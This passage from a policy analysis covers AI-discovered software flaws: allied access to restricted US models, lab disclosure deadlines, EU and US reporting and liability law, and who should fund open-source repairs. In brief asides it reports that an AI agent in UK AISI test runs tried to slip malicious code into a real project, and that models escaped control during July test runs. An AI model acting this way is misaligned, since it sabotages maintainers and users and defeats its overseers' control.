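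Most countries cannot realistically build an equivalent model of their own. The cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for such work. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws roughly 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much.

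One proposal is for allied governments to negotiate assurances like those countries already seek for energy and defence supplies. Under it, the United States would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies first, exempt them where possible and offer a remedy if it cut them off. National cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and teams responding to attacks would keep their access even when everyone else lost it.

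They also recommend keeping an open model's weights in the country as a fallback, with enough computers to run it. This takes a lot of hardware, since Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI processors for Kimi K3. It would also be worse than the best closed models at confirming exploits. In ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved a full takeover, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The fallback could still review code and sort alerts.

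### The American case for control

The US government has good reasons to want a say in who receives these models. Each new recipient adds to the risks of theft and distillation. Allies also have their own intelligence agencies. Britain's NCSC, for example, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, so it has the same two interests in software flaws as the NSA. A firm guarantee of access could stop American officials from acting quickly if someone found a serious way around a model's safeguards. The July test runs strengthen this case, because a foreign agency lost control of American models, though OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents.

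These reasons justify choosing recipients carefully, but not cutting off every foreign defender at once. A list of allied organisations, agreed in advance with security conditions, would address most of the American concerns. The United States seems to gain especially little by keeping models from UK AISI, which is much better funded than CAISI and now publishes more of its findings.

In August, Woodward and Rogoyski answered the objection that the June order was a one-off by arguing that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. If Politico's report of the White House's request is right, the next restriction came within weeks of their writing, this time without a formal order.

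A written guarantee might not hold either if policy in Washington changed. The paper compares AI with satellite navigation. The United States could deny access to GPS in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. An agreement on AI models would still be worth having, because it would make a sudden cut-off less likely and give allies time to switch to their fallback.

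### Sharing results and flaws between governments

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum in April 2024 on developing tests together and exchanging information about models. They were still cooperating in July 2026, when they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 within a week of the model's announcement.

Such cooperation is not yet common. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries' preparations for AI risks. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, and sharing risk information across borders was among the clearest gaps. The assessment used only public information, so it would have missed confidential arrangements between intelligence agencies.

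Governments can share test results more safely than details of unfixed flaws. A warning that a new model can take over a well-protected network lets an ally prepare without showing anyone how to attack. If a British test uncovered the libpane flaw, UK AISI should send the exploit only to the maintainers and give allied agencies just enough information to protect their most exposed systems.

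## Who is responsible for a flaw that an AI finds

No British or American law appears to require government testers who find a flaw like the one in libpane to tell the software's maintainers. A bank that finds the flaw with a restricted model also appears to be free to say nothing. Reporting is one of four duties. The others are fixing the flaw, installing the fix, and bearing the loss if an attacker gets in first.

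The table shows who had which duty in early December 2026. Law binds people whether or not they agree, and a contract binds those who signed it. A policy is a rule that an organisation sets for itself and can change, and custom is what people in the field expect of each other.

| | Report the flaw | Fix it | Install the fix | Pay for harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person using the model | Custom | None, unless it is their own software | None on other people's systems | Law, if they break into a system without permission |
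| Laboratory | Policy, for flaws its own staff find | Policy: Anthropic sends a suggested fix when it has one | None on other people's systems | No settled law |
| Volunteer maintainer | Custom: warn distributors and users | Custom | None | Contract: the licence disclaims liability |
| Commercial vendor | EU law, once attackers use the flaw; otherwise policy or contract | Contract; EU law from 11 December 2027 | Contract, if it runs the software for the customer | Contract, usually with a cap; law for some injuries |
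| Operator, such as a hospital | Law, for some serious incidents | None, though a contract may let it press the vendor | Law for US civilian agencies and some industries; otherwise custom | Law, towards people whose data or safety it must protect |
| Agency that learns of the flaw | Policy: in the US, the disclose-or-keep process | None | Law, on its own systems | Law, but immunity blocks most claims in the US |

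Nobody listed in the table has a legal duty to repair libpane itself. Its two volunteers do the work because people expect it of them, and they could stop at any time.

Contracts can also discourage reporting. The first Project Glasswing agreements had confidentiality terms, which Anthropic said the partners had asked for. Anthropic loosened these terms in May 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Partners may now report flaws to other companies, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, as Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* explains. No publicly known term requires them to do so.

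### Three disclosure policies

OpenAI announced its policy for flaws in other people's software in June 2025. The company explained in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that it had left deadlines open because it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to repair. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, dated 22 September 2025, keeps this approach.

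Google and Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion from the same trend and shortened their disclosure deadlines in November 2026. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, announced its change on 13 November, and Anthropic followed three days later. Both companies argued that when one model can find a flaw, someone else's probably can too, so a long embargo protects users less than it used to. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* give the new terms.

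| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Project Zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check before reporting | A security engineer reviews every report | A person normally confirms the flaw, except where maintainers accept unchecked reports | The team reports only flaws with a demonstrated security impact |
| Deadline before publication | None | 90 days; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days if critical or high and 45 days otherwise | 90 days; 60 days from 2 February 2027; 30 days from 3 January 2028 |
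| Suggested fix | Not promised | Included when its tools produce one, with an offer to help finish it | Left to the vendor |
| If the maintainer doesn't answer | May publish, or tell CISA or similar bodies | Aims to involve an outside coordinator after 30 days (15 from January), then publishes at the deadline | Publishes at the deadline |

If the libpane timeline fell in 2027, Anthropic's new policy would set a deadline of 4 April for the report of 5 March. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days, which would move the deadline to 18 April, two days before the volunteers had a fix. Anthropic could allow more time for an unusually difficult repair, but the volunteers could not count on it. Project Zero's 60 days would end on 4 May, after the volunteers had a fix but a week before the Linux distributions released it.

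Google Project Zero has also dropped the extra month it used to allow for installing a fix. Under its *90+30 policy*, Project Zero published the details of a flaw on day 77 if the vendor fixed it on day 47, and on day 113 if the vendor took until day 83. It now publishes on day 90 in both cases, which gives the faster vendor's customers 13 more days to update and the slower vendor's customers 23 fewer.

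The team's reason is that attackers can work out a flaw from its fix almost at once, so withholding the details gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still plans to wait 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details. The PHP case partly supports this wait. Attackers had the corrected source code from the first day, but few managed to break in, so a detailed explanation could still have helped the less skilled ones.

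The two also disagree about severity. Serious flaws are no easier for attackers to find than minor ones, so Project Zero ignores severity when it sets a disclosure deadline. But users lose more when a serious flaw becomes public before it is fixed, which is a reason to help the maintainer before the deadline.

In July 2025, Google's Project Zero began a trial of giving notice of a flaw without its details (Willis, 2025). The team names the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting the flaw. Under this policy, the maker of the hospital's appointment system would have known by mid-March that a libpane fix was coming. But an attacker with a good model would also have known which library to search, and that risk has grown since the trial began.

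All these deadlines start when the finder sends the report, and nothing limits how long the finder may wait to send it. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), by 2 November 2026 outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the flaws that Claude models found in open-source software, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of those to maintainers. The other 4,147 include duplicates and flaws that nobody will bother to fix, but the company says many are real and that it lacks the capacity to report them faster.

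Part of the wait is deliberate, since Anthropic tries to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of flaws. This is considerate, but it means the maintainers cannot judge for themselves which flaw is most urgent.

The policies also cover only the flaws that the companies' own staff find, not the many that trusted partners find with the same models. None of the policies gives a maintainer much to enforce. OpenAI states that its policy creates no contract or rights and that the company may depart from it.

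### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU has made some of these duties law. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products, including software, and severe incidents that affect the products' security. The duty covers products already on sale in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based.

ENISA runs the website that takes the reports. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), the manufacturer files with one national incident response team, usually in the country of its main EU office, and ENISA normally gets a copy at the same time. The national team then alerts the other countries where the product is available.

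Suppose attackers start using the libpane flaw against the appointment system, and the system's maker learns of this at 9 a.m. on 20 May. The maker must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on 21 May and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on 23 May. If its corrected version is ready on 10 June, the final report is due by 24 June. The maker must also inform affected users, as Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* points out. This last requirement is probably the most useful one for the hospital, which didn't install the update until 15 June.

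Most flaws that AI finds don't trigger these reporting duties. A manufacturer has to report a flaw only if it has reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it without the system owner's permission, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*. The reporting deadline starts to run only once the manufacturer has made a prompt first assessment and is reasonably certain of the exploitation. A company could therefore use Mythos 5 to find 500 flaws in its own product and not have to report any of them to the authorities.

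Requiring reports only for flaws that are being exploited gives governments less warning, but it also avoids creating another central store of unfixed flaws. When nobody is exploiting a flaw, the maintainer needs the information far more than ENISA does.

The reporting duty began on schedule. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, the European Commission still gave 11 December 2027 in September as the start of the Act's main obligations, which national market surveillance authorities will enforce. From then on, manufacturers must handle flaws for as long as they support a product. Article 13 extends this duty to components, so a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source library inside its product will have to tell the library's maintainer, repair its own product, and share any fix it writes.

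The Act imposes lighter duties on open-source projects. Volunteers who publish software without making a business of it, such as those behind libpane, are not manufacturers. Foundations and similar bodies that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use are "stewards", and the PHP Foundation is probably one. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but the Act exempts them from fines. Their reporting duties start in December 2027.

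### Scattered duties in the United States

American law has no equivalent of the Act. Companies that make internet-connected medical devices must show the Food and Drug Administration how they will find and fix flaws. Publicly traded companies must tell investors about serious cyber incidents, and state laws require notice to people whose personal data has been stolen. None of these rules would require anyone to report the libpane flaw on the day it was discovered, because libpane is not a medical device and the other duties begin only after an incident.

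The rules on installing fixes are also uneven. Directive 26-04 gives civilian federal agencies deadlines, but a private company usually learns what the law expected of it only after something has gone wrong. In January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission warned companies that used Log4j, an open-source library, that it might take legal action if they failed to deal with a flaw in it. The warning was not directed at the library's maintainers. It cited Equifax, a credit bureau that agreed to pay up to $700 million after leaving a known flaw unfixed and losing the data of 147 million people.

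If an attacker uses the libpane flaw to shut down an American hospital, the hospital will probably bear most of the cost. Open-source licences such as the MIT licence provide the software without a warranty and disclaim liability. The maker of the appointment system has probably limited its liability in the sales contract. American courts are often reluctant to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial, although an injured patient would have a stronger case.

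It makes sense to protect the volunteers. If they could lose their homes over a library they give away, they would take it down. The argument is much weaker for a company that charges for the appointment system and could buy insurance.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so someone injured by a defect in it does not have to prove negligence. Free software supplied outside a business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a product is liable for its defects. Only people can claim compensation, not organisations. A patient injured by a defect in a hospital's software could claim, for example, but the hospital could not recover its lost income.

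Neither US nor European law appears to settle whether a laboratory owes anything to the victims of a flaw that it had found but not yet reported.

### The cost of checking a report

A model can write a plausible report in minutes, and a maintainer must then check whether it is true. The lead developer of curl says security reports have doubled in a year, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. Google, which can pay people to read reports, now gets 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, according to its *Expanding Transparency*.

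PHP's developers handled more than 100 unusable reports from July onward. If each took two hours, the developers spent more than five working weeks on them without making PHP any safer.

Some senders submit much better reports. Since October, Anthropic has offered open-source projects a free scanner that sends them its findings without human review. Penetration testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version and found that one was invalid and 11 were real but duplicates, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called Anthropic's reports "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people".

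Even when a report is accurate, someone still has to fix the flaw. As of June, maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported to them, or 6%. By 2 November they had fixed 629 of 5,087, or 12%. Outsiders counted only 217 fixes at about the same time, perhaps because Anthropic includes fixes that maintainers released without an announcement. Anthropic sent nearly two thirds of the 5,087 reports without an outside firm checking them first, in some cases because the maintainers wanted to receive them unchecked.

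Security researchers disagree about the new deadlines. Marcus Hutchins warned that eventually "the software maintainers are just going to burn out and give up", as quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had taken no more than 30 days to fix every bug her team reported in 2026, except one that took 31.

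Her figures are encouraging, but they describe carefully documented reports from a single team. They show that volunteers can meet a 30-day deadline for one such report, but volunteers may not be able to meet it for the seven or so that Anthropic has sent the average project, plus any from other companies and researchers. Large vendors have also complained. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that some feared having to put Project Zero's bugs ahead of more serious ones, and that others might stop trying to meet the deadline.

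In response, Anthropic will keep sending guidance with each report, plus a fix where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. It also gave maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day limit. Findings from its free scanner have no deadline unless Anthropic later confirms them. But the company intends the scanner for teams that already keep up with their serious reports, so a project like libpane may not get this help until it has caught up and needs it less.

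### Who should repair the flaw, and who should pay

Anyone whose model can find a flaw can usually ask it for a fix too, so it seems reasonable to expect finders to supply and test one. But maintainers must understand the new code before they accept it, and they will have to look after it for years. Every proposed repair for PHP's old memory problem had a drawback, and an outsider could not have known which drawback the project would tolerate. Maintainers also have to be suspicious of code from strangers, since an AI agent in UK AISI's July test runs tried to get malicious code into a real project.

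A strict rule would also silence a researcher who can prove a flaw but can't repair it. It would be better to expect fixes only from laboratories and large companies, and to ask everyone else for a test. For libpane, the test could be an image with a false width that crashes the old version but not a corrected one. The volunteers could then write the fix their own way and know when it worked.

Another proposal is for AI laboratories to fund the repairs. The Atlantic Council argues that finding and disclosing flaws will probably fail to secure open-source software if nobody maintains the projects' ability to respond. Laboratories decide how many reports to send and get publicity from the totals, but they didn't write the faulty code. If they had to pay for each flaw they reported, they might look for fewer, while attackers would keep looking. A grant that doesn't depend on the number of reports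 avoids this problem. It should be in money because maintainers can't cover their living expenses with credits for using a model, and most of what Anthropic has offered so far has been credits.

Companies that sell products built on open-source code have a more lasting obligation. The maker of the appointment system avoided the cost of writing an image library, and it will keep saving that money after the present rush of AI reports ends. But thousands of other companies use libpane too, and each can wait for another to pay. A company might also repair only its own copy, or use its money to push the project towards features it wants.

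The Cyber Resilience Act will partly address this by requiring manufacturers to share their fixes, but it doesn't require them to pay the volunteers who have to read those fixes. If a dozen manufacturers find the same flaw, libpane's maintainers could get a dozen different fixes.

Governments could pay because secure shared software benefits everyone, including people who never buy anything from the companies that use it. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for the 2024 audit of PHP. The two-year delay after that audit shows why funding has to cover more than finding flaws. Critics can fairly object that taxpayers would be subsidising profitable companies and that a grant can disappear after an election. Some maintainers may also not want money from a government whose intelligence agencies collect flaws.

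Vendors seem the fairest source of steady funding, because they earn money from the code and governments can regulate them when they sell a product. Laboratories should pay for the sudden extra work their scans cause. Public money is most useful for software that hospitals and local governments need but no large company depends on.

### The libpane flaw, found by a partner and by an agency

Suppose the maker of the appointment system is a trusted partner and finds the libpane flaw on 2 March 2027 while scanning its own product, which it sells in the United States and Europe. Its agreement with the laboratory lets it tell libpane's volunteers about the flaw, and by custom it should, but no law requires it to until December. The laboratory's disclosure policy doesn't apply, because the laboratory didn't find the flaw.

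The company should report the flaw to the volunteers, with its fix and a test, and agree on a date with them before it sends its customers an update. Quietly correcting its own copy of libpane first would protect the hospital sooner, but the update would also point attackers to the flaw in thousands of other programs that contain the library.

The hospital then has to install the update. If it waits 35 days and loses patients' records, regulators will probably question the hospital first. It can seek some of the cost from the company if their contract allows it, but it can't expect anything from the volunteers.

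Now suppose that NSA staff find the same flaw on the same day while reviewing an unreleased model under Executive Order 14409. They have no product to repair or customers to protect. The government would decide whether to tell the volunteers through its disclose-or-keep process, unless the testing agreement exempts the flaw from that process. The laboratory may never learn of the flaw. If the government keeps it secret and a criminal finds it in May, the hospital still bears the loss. The hospital probably wouldn't find out that the NSA had known, and a claim against the agency would almost certainly fail.

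One clause in the access agreement would cover both cases. Anyone who uses the model to confirm a flaw in somebody else's software would have to tell the software's maintainer within, for example, seven days. A laboratory can add this clause to its contracts with partners without a new law. An intelligence agency would be harder to persuade, but it could at least be required to request an exception each time, and the government could publish how many it had granted.
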